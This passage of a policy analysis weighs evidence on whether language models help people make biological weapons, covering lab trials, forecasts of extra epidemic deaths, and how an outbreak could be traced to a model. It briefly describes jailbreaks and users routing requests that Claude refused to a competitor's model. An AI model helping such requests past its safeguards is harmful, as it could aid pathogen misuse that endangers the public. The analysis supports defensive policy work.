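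The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also run laboratory studies. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no sample sizes and no success rate for people without a model, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the model helped. The heavier users may simply have been more persistent, asking more questions and also trying harder at the bench. Hong and colleagues looked for a link between heavier use and success in cell culture and found no clear sign of one, though their data were too sparse to rule it out.

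As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised bench trial with 2026 models, or one with trained biologists. The nearest thing to evidence about trained people is a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT on how scientists use AI. According to Hall's summary in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the report found that researchers use AI a great deal, but that it helps them less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

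### Why desk results did not carry over

The most familiar explanation is that bench work takes hands-on skill, which biologists call tacit knowledge and people learn by doing the work or watching somebody else do it. A text conversation teaches this poorly, and participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

But hands-on skill can't fully explain these results. Specialists had expected cell culture to be especially hard for novices because it depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the control group managed it, and it was the task where models seemed to help most. DNA assembly depends more on precise details, which should suit a language model, but the models gave no advantage there in the end.

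Hong and colleagues found a possible explanation in the chat logs, which show that the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than the others but were right no more often. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a fuller analysis of the logs by SecureBio and RAND, also found frequent bad advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. At a bench, an error that a novice misses may take days to show up as a failed experiment.

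Some participants also used the models badly. Everyone had four hours of training in using them, but 40 percent of the group with models never sent one a picture, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

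These explanations lead to different predictions. If a lack of hands-on skill was the main barrier, better text models will change little. If bad questions were the problem, uplift will grow as people get used to the tools. If wrong answers were the problem, newer models may already have removed much of it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice than the mid-2025 ones did, including on the DNA task. That is a reason to doubt that the 2025 result applies to current models, but better advice might not make novices more successful, as the contrast between desk and bench results showed.

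Forecasters don't expect a large change. After learning the trial's result, the group surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7 percent of novices with models would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. Their forecasts for the first trial had been much too high.

### Novices or experts?

Some critics think the trial tested the wrong people. Trained users know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. On this view, models will have been helping people with partial training long before a bench trial shows that novices succeed. The anthrax letters of 2001 offer some support, since investigators concluded that a professional scientist sent them.

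The argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose that one person in a million would start a deadly outbreak if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with doctorates. A biologist would then have to be 1,500 times as likely as a novice to succeed for the two groups to pose equal risk. The actual ratio could be even higher, because a novice's chance of completing a real attack may be close to zero. The calculation also assumes that training is unrelated to motive, and nobody has good data on that.

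People with some relevant education, such as a biology degree, fall between these two groups. They far outnumber specialists and are far more able than beginners. They seem to me the most informative people to test next, and they are easier to recruit than specialists. Active Site has said its method could extend to other skill levels, including doctoral students.

Trials with specialists are harder to run. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, lists several reasons. (Its researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial.) Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at a standard task, and dual-use work needs stricter oversight. Experts also differ from one another much more than beginners do, which makes two small groups hard to compare. One remedy is a crossover design, in which each expert does two matched tasks,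 one with a model and one without, and half the experts start with the model. Researchers can then compare each expert's two results, though what the expert learns from the first task may help with the second.

### A trial that policymakers could use

A trial meant to guide policy should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would change a decision. If that effect is a doubling in the rate of a rare success, the trial needs about 640 participants. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. At the same cost per participant, a trial of 640 would cost about $8 million, though it should cost somewhat less because many of the expenses do not rise with the number of participants. The companies whose models it would test could pay for this much more easily than a non-profit could.

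Researchers can also get data on every stage of the work from every participant by letting people attempt each stage even if they failed the previous one, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. They also argue that such studies should give up on statistical significance and concentrate on describing how people use the models. I think this concedes too much. Descriptions can show where a safeguard might help, but a government needs a count and a comparison group to know whether a model doubles the number of capable people.

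As in desk trials, the right comparison group depends on the decision. A third group using an older open-weight model would show the benefit of withholding the newest one, since the older model will stay available either way. It would also help to agree before the trial which results would lead to which actions. METR found it useful to collect forecasts beforehand because they made clear how surprising the result was.

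Speed is the hardest requirement to meet. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and METR counts four frontier models released while the trial was running. METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, with quick question sets for each model in between. The trials would show whether scores on the question sets still predict anything about real work. METR thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such trials well, more than a shortage of money.

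Under this schedule, developers would release some models months before anyone learned how much those models help people at the bench. METR considers that tolerable for a hosted model if misuse is unlikely in the meantime, because the provider can tighten its safeguards if a trial gives a bad result. It wants developers to build those safeguards in advance, since recent safeguards probably took months to build. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a trial of one would have to finish before the release to make a difference.

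## How many deaths do forecasters expect, and how do they arrive at the figure?

Forecasters mostly put the annual chance of a large human-caused epidemic at a few tenths of one percent, and at around 1 percent if language models gave many more people the skill to start one. In the most detailed calculation, that increase amounts to an average of about 12,000 extra deaths a year. In most years the number would be zero, but in a rare year it could exceed a million.

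### The basic sum

Any estimate of this kind depends on a multiplication, even if the forecaster never writes it down:

expected deaths per year = *A* × *S* × *E* × *D*.

The expected number of deaths per year is *A* × *S* × *E* × *D*. *A* is the number of people who try to release a pathogen in a year, *S* is the chance that an attempt ends in the release of a working pathogen, *E* is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and *D* is the average number of deaths in such an epidemic. In a made-up example, 10 people try each year, 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 1 release in 5 grows into an epidemic, and an epidemic kills a million people on average. The expected toll is then 10 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 deaths a year.

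A language model most directly affects *S*, the chance of success. If it doubled *S* in the invented case, expected deaths would double to 4,000. *A* could also rise, because people who now consider the project hopeless might try it. If twice as many people also tried, expected deaths would reach 8,000. *E* and *D* would change only if a model helped someone find a more dangerous pathogen than those already known.

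Bench trials measure part of *S* and none of the other terms, so forecasters have to estimate the rest to arrive at a number of deaths. Some give a single probability for the whole chain, and others estimate each term and multiply the estimates.

### Asking for a single probability

The main survey of the first kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had a background in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Everyone estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a specified ability by early 2026.

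| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3 percent a year means about one such epidemic every 330 years. Multiplying that risk by 100,000 deaths gives 300 expected deaths a year, and a risk of 1.5 percent gives 1,500. Both figures are minimums, because the question covered only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, and some would kill far more.

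The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent reflects more than the expected effect of skill at virology questions. Respondents had to imagine a world in which models had become this good by early 2026. AI would probably be advancing quickly in other ways in that world, and some of those advances would add to the risk.

Under the safeguards, developers would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Major economies would also require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen customers and orders. In the influenza scenario, these measures together lowered the estimated risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, removing nearly 90 percent of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. Accounts of the survey sometimes wrongly give the starting figure as 1.5 percent. The 0.4 percent assumes both controls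 on models and controls on DNA, so it doesn't show which would reduce the risk more.

In this survey, experts and superforecasters gave similar median estimates of the present risk and of the increase, and both groups expected the safeguards to work well.

### Estimating each term

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, takes the second approach. It covers only individuals and very small groups who make a virus and release it deliberately, and excludes states, larger organisations, accidents and weapons such as anthrax. Righetti defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills at least 10,000 people.

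He divided potential attackers into three groups and estimated how many people in each could succeed and how many would try. He then changed some estimates for a scenario in which AI helps an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack that expert judges consider satisfactory. In the table, an arrow marks each estimate that changes.

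| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, would get past police and other practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| **Annual chance of an attack** | **0.6% → 1.2%** | **0.2% → 3.4%** | **0.1% → 1.0%** |

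The bottom row is the product of the rows above it. Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his arithmetic works only if it is the share who get through. The three groups' annual chances of producing an attack add up to 0.8 percent without the AI scenario and 5.7 percent with it. Righetti assumes that one attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.16 percent without the scenario and 1.1 percent with it. He runs 100,000 simulations that draw each term from a range and gets 0.15 and 1.05 percent, usually rounding the second to 1.0.

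Based on the figures in the table, biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk without the AI scenario, although they are by far the smallest group. In the scenario, science and engineering graduates account for about 60 percent. If Righetti's inputs are roughly right, safeguards that focus on specialists suit the present risk but would miss most of the risk he expects from better models.

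Nearly half of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that the share of graduates and others who would try doubles, because an easier project attracts more people. If that share stayed the same, the annual risk would reach only about 0.7 percent. One of his reviewers left the share unchanged because raising it seemed too speculative. The assumption is plausible, but no trial of a language model can test it, since it concerns what people want to do.

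The terms interact strongly in Righetti's simulations. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to try rises, to one person in a million. When both rise together, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

### From probability to deaths

The estimate of deaths comes from natural epidemics, because there is no deliberate epidemic to study. Righetti uses an average of 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. His simulations give 2,000 deaths a year without the AI scenario and 14,000 with it. The difference, 12,000 extra deaths a year, is the figure people usually quote. At $8.75 million per life, a value that the US government uses in cost-benefit analysis, this comes to about $100 billion a year.

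These headline figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 extra deaths a year divided by a 0.85 percentage point rise in annual risk), which is lower than his stated average of 2.5 million. With that average, the increase would have been about 21,000 deaths a year.

The gap arises because Righetti's headline figures are medians. A median is the middle result of the simulations, so the few in which tens of millions of people die barely affect it. "Expected deaths" usually means the average over all the simulations, which those few raise substantially. His 90 percent ranges run from 146 to 35,000 deaths without the AI scenario and from 1,200 to 305,000 with it. If the results follow a log-normal curve, which is common for quantities that come from multiplying uncertain terms, the averages are roughly four times the medians, and the increase would be around 50,000 deaths a year.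 A government that compares this risk with other causes of death should use the average, so 12,000 is probably too low on Righetti's own assumptions.

GovAI's summary page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives another set of figures, in which the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. It puts the resulting harm at about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion a year, which implies about 2 million deaths per epidemic. The two percentages match the medians of the 11 people who reviewed the report. The full report is the better source for Righetti's own view because it shows the calculations.

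Those reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters. As a group, they estimated 2,000 deaths a year, rising to 8,000. The six experts' estimate rose from 5,000 to 7,000, an increase one sixth the size of Righetti's. This moderate agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the reviewers had read his draft and his reasoning before they gave their own numbers. Some of their individual ranges for the same term did not overlap.

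Righetti also considers AI that helps people discover new dangerous viruses. In that scenario the risk rises only a little further, to 1.3 percent a year, but he assumes 10 million deaths per epidemic, and the annual figure for deaths reaches 52,000.

### Did the forecasters understand the models?

The respondents in the 2025 survey badly misjudged how soon AI would match the best team of virologists on the virology test. The median forecast in the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, was some time after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the team by April 2025.

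Taken literally, this means that the experts' forecast for 2028 should be 1.5 percent, because its condition has been met. But someone who expects an ability to arrive in the 2030s will probably imagine a model that is also much more capable in other ways than o3 was, so the 1.5 percent may describe the danger from that more capable model.

A later survey supports this interpretation. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people about the Active Site trial and about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined this time as one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. By then o3 had matched the virologists, but the median forecast was still 0.3 percent. When 65 of the respondents learned that models had not helped novices finish the laboratory tasks, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2 percent. Among the 15 people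 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the risk would change if a repeat of the trial found much larger effects. The median forecast was 0.7 percent if a quarter of the assisted novices and 5 percent of the others finished all the core tasks. It was 1.3 percent if half of the assisted novices finished them, almost the same as the 1.25 percent that the earlier panel gave for a similar scenario.

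| Forecast | Event | Lower-risk case | If AI helps far more people succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| Parry and colleagues, after the trial | Human-caused, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Righetti | Deliberate, by individuals or very small groups, at least 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | As above | 0.1% | 0.6% |

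The rows agree well, but they are not four independent estimates. The same institute ran the first two surveys and recommended the superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's work. Individual forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round of Parry's survey, a quarter of respondents gave 0.005 percent or less and a quarter gave 1 percent or more, a 200-fold gap. The range narrowed in the second round, but by then respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

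No trial has yet found the effect that the right-hand column assumes. At the top of the Active Site trial's confidence interval, models would raise the success rate by about ten percentage points. The improvement in Righetti's scenario is therefore barely compatible with the trial, which also used easier tasks than he has in mind. One of his reviewers wrote that they did not see AI solving the technical problems for a lone attacker. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had earlier described research on the subject as young and often speculative. Because both judgements came before the 2026 models, which give better laboratory advice, they are stronger as criticism of the evidence than as predictions.

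Two other forecasts, from 2025 and 2026, cover more kinds of event and can't be converted into deaths from disease. In August 2025, participants in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 7 percent chance that human bioengineering would cause a major epidemic before 2030. That is about 1.7 percent a year, well above the other estimates of the present risk, but it includes epidemics among animals and plants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026 about catastrophes of any kind in which AI played a part and more than a tenth of humanity died. Their median estimate of the chance by 2030 was 0.08 percent if AI progressed slowly and 1 percent if it progressed rapidly.

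### What the 2022 tournament found

Forecasters had answered similar questions before ChatGPT was released. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Williams, describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of them specialists in biological risk. Participants made their own forecasts, then debated them in teams and revised them.

The superforecasters' median forecast was that non-state groups would carry out 0.038 attacks killing more than 100,000 people each by 2050, or about a 0.14 percent chance of one each year. This is close to Righetti's 0.15 percent, although he counts smaller epidemics and fewer kinds of attacker. For human extinction from an engineered pathogen, the superforecasters' estimate was 0.01 percent and the biological specialists' was 1 percent.

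The specialists' answers were also hard to reconcile. They gave a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period, but their median estimate of the number of biological attacks with over 100,000 deaths was zero. The periods differed, but that is unlikely to explain all of the discrepancy. Williams suggests that the specialists may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific ways such a disaster could happen. Evidently, rewording a question about a rare event can change the answer by more than any effect that researchers attribute to language models.

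It is also unclear whom these specialists represent. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on threats to human survival, and Williams and her colleagues later said that their specialists were probably more worried than the field as a whole. Only seven of the 14 completed the final survey. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) nevertheless treats the tournament as the gold standard when it weighs the benefits of research against biological danger, arguing that nothing better exists. That is a fair defence, but the results of such a calculation depend heavily on which group's forecasts it uses.

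### Could anyone find out who is right?

It will take many years to learn from events whether these forecasts are accurate. Ten years without a large human-caused epidemic would be only weak evidence that the risk is 0.3 percent a year rather than five times higher, because the chance of such a decade is 97 percent at the lower risk and 86 percent at the higher one. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and it is unknown whether their skill carries over to events this rare. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which summarises a workshop on such methods, lists the lack of real outcomes to check forecasts against as a central unsolved problem.

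Some of the individual terms are easier to check. Larger bench trials would narrow the estimates of laboratory success, and test purchases could show how often DNA sellers stop a suspicious order. Intent is much harder to check. Based on past plots with chemical and biological weapons, Righetti estimated that about 0.01 science graduates per million would attempt an attack in a given year. Attempts to kill American presidents suggested a rate ten times higher, and he settled on 0.03 per million.

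Public records may also miss most of the people who intend to carry out an attack. For ricin, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told him that the true number of people with such intentions was above ten a year. Police and intelligence agencies don't publish every plot they stop, so they may be able to estimate this number better than any outside forecaster.

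## After an outbreak, could anyone show that a model had helped?

Investigators could probably show that the person behind an outbreak had used a language model, provided they caught the person and the records still existed. Showing that the model made a difference would be much harder and might be impossible. They would need to answer four questions in order:

1. Was the outbreak deliberate, or at least the result of recklessness?
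2. Who caused it?
3. Did that person use a model to prepare?
4. Would the attempt have failed, come later or done less harm without the model?

Each answer depends on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose investigators are 90 percent sure that an outbreak was deliberate. If it was, they are 80 percent sure that they have the right suspect. If they do, they are 90 percent sure that the suspect used a model, and if so, they think there is a 30 percent chance that the suspect needed it. The chance that all four things are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 19 percent. Past investigations have often stalled over intent or the culprit's identity, well before anyone would have looked at chat logs.

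### Was it deliberate?

Epidemiologists first ask who fell ill, when, where, and what the patients had in common. Most outbreaks have an ordinary explanation, such as a contaminated delivery or an infected cook. A pattern that no ordinary source explains suggests a deliberate act, but investigators will recognise this only if they consider the possibility.

The 1984 salmonella outbreak in Oregon looked odd from the start. Doctors identified the bacterium within four days of the first reported cases, and samples from different restaurants had the same genetic profile, which suggested a single origin. Yet the contaminated food differed from one restaurant to the next, and guests at private banquets stayed well although the same staff had served them the same food. According to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, investigators nevertheless concluded in November 1984 that poor food handling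 had caused the outbreak.

The first public accusation came from James Weaver, an Oregon congressman. In a speech to Congress on 28 February 1985, he argued that the contamination was sabotage and called for a criminal investigation of the Rajneeshee commune. Critics called him paranoid and prejudiced. Several members later confessed during criminal investigations of the commune, and investigators found a laboratory there with a vial of the outbreak strain. The genetic match was strong evidence, but investigators could make it only once they knew where to look.

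Investigators have not even established whether COVID-19 had a natural or an accidental origin. An expert group advising the World Health Organization reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to a jump from animals to people. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not shared information the group had requested, including genetic sequences from early patients. American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin, though they agree that nobody developed the virus as a weapon. The main obstacle is missing evidence about what happened in Wuhan in late 2019, rather than a lack of genetic data on the virus itself, which scientists have studied more closely than almost any other.

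Genetic analysis can sometimes show that somebody has engineered a microbe. A negative result is weak evidence against an attack, because an attacker can release a natural strain. The anthrax used in the 2001 letter attacks, for example, was not engineered.

### Who did it?

Specialists in microbial forensics compare the genome of an outbreak strain with genomes from laboratory samples and earlier outbreaks, looking for shared rare mutations. A shared mutation narrows the list of possible sources. To treat it as proof of origin, investigators must also know how common the mutation is elsewhere and whether it could have arisen independently in each strain.

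The FBI helped to create this field during the anthrax inquiry, and in 2008 it asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to check the work. The National Research Council's resulting *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that investigators had identified the strain correctly and efficiently. Laboratories around the world had shared that strain, so the FBI collected samples from them and screened these for four genetic markers present in the anthrax from the letters. The results were consistent with that anthrax having originated from a particular flask at a US Army laboratory.

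The National Research Council's reviewers found the scientific evidence consistent with the anthrax having come from the flask, but concluded that this evidence was not enough on its own to identify the source definitively. The FBI had given laboratories imprecise instructions for preparing their samples and had not rigorously explored whether the same mutations had arisen independently. The Justice Department had overstated how conclusive the link to the flask was.

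The reviewers assessed only the science and took no position on guilt, and the Justice Department also relied on ordinary detective work, so the review doesn't show that the FBI accused the wrong man. But no court tested the department's case against Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist it named, because he died in July 2008. By the time the department closed the case in February 2010, the FBI had spent 600,000 working hours on it, or roughly 300 years of full-time work for one person. Investigators had interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses and drawn on 29 laboratories.

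The reviewers also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the attacker had needed, and could say only that the preparation took between a few days and several months. If that is typical, nobody will be able to infer from a microbe that its maker must have had expert help. A specialist working alone and a less skilled person with a good chatbot could leave the same biological evidence.

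### Did the suspect use a model?

Evidence of use would come mainly from the suspect's devices and from the company that ran the model. Police already know how to search devices. The anthrax investigators reviewed 26,000 emails and about four terabytes of computer data, and a similar search today might find saved conversations, copied answers or a downloaded model. The company may hold the text and time of each message, payment details, and a record of anything its safety systems flagged.

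Good records can also show what happened away from the computer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired one, and within hours its members asked Claude why the rocket had failed. Investigators would be able to learn from a log like that when an attempt took place, what went wrong and what advice the model then gave.

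However, several people may use the same account. One Claude account in the same collection of cases belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some business services also operate with zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no copy of what passes through them. Companies buy this for good reasons, such as protecting medical or commercial secrets, but it leaves no copy that a court could order the provider to hand over.

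Even where a provider keeps records, they may not last long enough. Under consumer policies published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic normally removed deleted conversations from their systems within about 30 days. Anthropic kept conversations for up to two years if its safety systems had flagged them. If the Oregon attackers had used a chatbot and deleted their chats, the 30 days would have run out months before Weaver's speech. The two-year limit would have been long enough in that case, but it would have run out early in the anthrax inquiry, which lasted more than eight years.

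Open-weight models leave no provider record. A website's download log might show who obtained a copy, but many other people will have downloaded the same file for ordinary reasons. If the user has destroyed the computer, there may be no evidence left.

People can also combine the two kinds of model. According to Anthropic, a consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's design work but did not affect the system. In a case like this, a provider's records would cover some of the preparation but not what was done later with local models.

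The evidence is therefore lopsided. Finding a relevant conversation would show that the suspect used a model, but finding none would show very little.

### Did the model make the difference?

The records would sometimes come close to showing whether a model had helped. If a suspect had failed at the same step for months and succeeded a day after a model corrected the mistake, most people would conclude that the model had helped. If the model's advice was mostly wrong, or the suspect had already succeeded before asking, they would conclude that it had not. Without such details, investigators have to rely on trials that measure how much models help people in general.

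If RR is the success rate with a model divided by the rate without one, then

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR.

The best estimate from the Active Site trial was that models multiplied novices' chance of success at a typical laboratory task by 1.42. For every 100 people who would succeed without a model, 142 would succeed with one, so the model accounts for 42 of those 142 successes, or about 30 percent. At the top of the trial's range the ratio was 2.62, and the model would account for 162 of every 262 successes, or about 62 percent. At the bottom the ratio was 0.74, which would mean that models reduced novices' chance of success and accounted for no extra successes.

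| Where the ratio comes from | Ratio | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site bench trial, best estimate | 1.42 | 30% |
| A doubling | 2 | 50% |
| Active Site bench trial, top of the range | 2.62 | 62% |
| Novices' accuracy on desk questions (Zhang and colleagues) | About 3.5 | About 71% |
| Righetti's scenario, science graduates making a virus (1% to 11%) | 11 | 91% |

The last row is an assumption about future models, and the desk result measures correct answers, not attacks. For laboratory work, the evidence so far is consistent with almost any value between zero and nearly two thirds.

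Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50 percent. If nothing else is known about a successful attempt, the chance that it depended on the model equals the attributable fraction. That fraction exceeds one half only if the model added more successes than would have happened anyway, which means the success rate with the model must be more than double the rate without it. American courts have sometimes applied the same rule in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. To reach a probability *q*, the ratio of the two rates must be at least 1 / (1 − *q*), so a stricter standard of 95 percent would require a ratio of at least 20.

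The formula can understate how often success depended on the model, because it assumes that a model never ruins an attempt that would have succeeded without it. Suppose that 2 people in 1,000 succeed without a model and 3 in 1,000 succeed with one. The model may have added one success to two that would have happened anyway. Or its bad advice may have ruined those two attempts while its help allowed three other people to succeed, in which case every assisted success depended on it. The trial's counts would be the same either way. A ratio above 2 would therefore be enough to meet the civil standard if the trial resembled the real case, but a lower ratio would not prove that the suspect could have succeeded alone. Models did give bad advice in the Active Site trial, so this is a practical concern.

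The trial may also differ greatly from the real case. A suspect could have had more training than the volunteers, a newer model, or several years instead of eight weeks. The formula also counts only successes, so it misses cases where a model made an attack happen sooner or made it deadlier.

The choice of comparison would also matter in court. A company being sued could argue that the suspect would otherwise have used a competitor's model. That argument might protect each company, even if the attack would have been impossible without a language model.

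### What Anthropic found in its own records

The five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 are the best public example of what a provider can and cannot learn from its records.

| Subject | What the user wanted from Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | A grant application for research to make the virus spread more easily and escape immunity | Blocked the requests for the application, but Claude later helped to edit write-ups of the research |
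| Bird flu | Help over several weeks with planning, data analysis and writing, for research on how the virus adapts to mammals | Kept the work off stronger models, but it went ahead on weaker ones |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox | A complete grant application for research on how the viruses evade immunity | Did not block it, and Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
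| Animal venoms | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them, with painkillers among the stated aims | Blocked little |
| Toxins | Redesign of several toxins by computer, and help writing progress reports | Blocked little |

The Fox Business headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* is misleading, because Anthropic didn't block most of this work as it happened. It stopped the work afterwards by banning accounts, often because the users were in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. One ban was on the operator of a platform that served dozens of life scientists and was the source of the chikungunya requests. The operator regained access within days.

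Anthropic judged that Claude gave the bird flu researcher only limited help, most of it clerical. It does not claim that any of the five cases shows that an attack is near. It has not published a comparison between what the scientists did with Claude and what they could have done without it, so the cases are evidence that people used Claude, but not that it made a difference.

Anthropic also could not establish intent, because all of the research had legitimate uses too. It points to Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in such a programme could describe the work honestly to a chatbot without hinting at its purpose.

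Some details did look suspicious. The chikungunya research was planned for a military institute, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, was concerning at a military institution. But he said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn it into a weapon, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

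Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from Anthropic's account what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. The pathogens were current threats to public health, and the American military also studies diseases that might affect its troops. Hiding one's location could be a sign of a secret programme, but an ambitious scientist could equally do it to get a tool that foreign rivals already have. To tell the difference, Koblentz would look at the researchers' publications, funding and institutions, and at any independent evidence of a weapons programme. Chat logs are unlikely to contain much of this information.

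Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, was less cautious, telling Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using American models. Anthropic says it does not assert that the scientists intended harm. Press summaries also made one case sound worse than it was. Gounder describes the orthopoxvirus application as an attempt to help the viruses evade immune defences, whereas Anthropic says it focused explicitly on weakening the viruses. The same knowledge could, however, serve either purpose.

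Outsiders can't check any of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, partly because naming people who may be innocent could put them in danger. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an anonymous X user who complained that journalists were repeating claims nobody could verify, which is a fair complaint despite the weak source. Weber and another former official read the account before publication, but that isn't the same as examining the company's records. Anthropic did share findings from the chikungunya case with government authorities and the other AI companies affected, so some people outside the company may know more.

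### What would make an investigation possible

Four kinds of policy could help, each with a different problem. Companies could report suspicious use to the authorities, keep records for longer, and share what they find with one another. Governments could set up an independent body to investigate serious incidents.

Reporting is the only one of these that might prevent an outbreak as well as help to explain it. At present it depends largely on goodwill. Gounder notes that no American law required Anthropic to publish its five cases. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company but pointed out that its efforts were voluntary.

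Deciding what to report is hard. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A duty to report everything with a possible harmful use would send the authorities too many reports of legitimate biology. A duty to report only open threats would be easy to follow but would miss people who are careful to hide their intentions. It would catch cases like one that Google disclosed the same week, in which somebody asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons*. A sensible rule might cover such explicit requests, plus high-risk research combined with signs of deliberate concealment. Koblentz's objection still applies to the second group,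 so a report should prompt a closer look and not count as an accusation.

Keeping records is less ambitious but probably more important, because investigators can't recover deleted conversations. Companies could limit long-term storage to the small share of chats that their systems flag as high-risk biology, and release those only under a court order. A government could also order providers to suspend deletion as soon as it suspects that an outbreak is deliberate. The order would need to come quickly. With chats deleted after 30 days, an order in the Oregon case would have had to come while officials still thought careless cooks had caused the outbreak. Flagging would also miss some relevant chats, because Anthropic's classifier was never designed to catch some of the work in the venom and toxin cases.

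Sharing information between companies matters when someone uses several companies' models. The platform in the chikungunya case sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse, and Anthropic has not publicly said which model it was or whether it answered. Anthropic's records show what the researchers wanted, but only the competitor's records could show what they received from its model. If companies share names too freely, one mistaken flag could get an innocent scientist banned by all of them at once. They could reduce that risk by sharing account details only after a person has reviewed the case, and by letting the scientist appeal.

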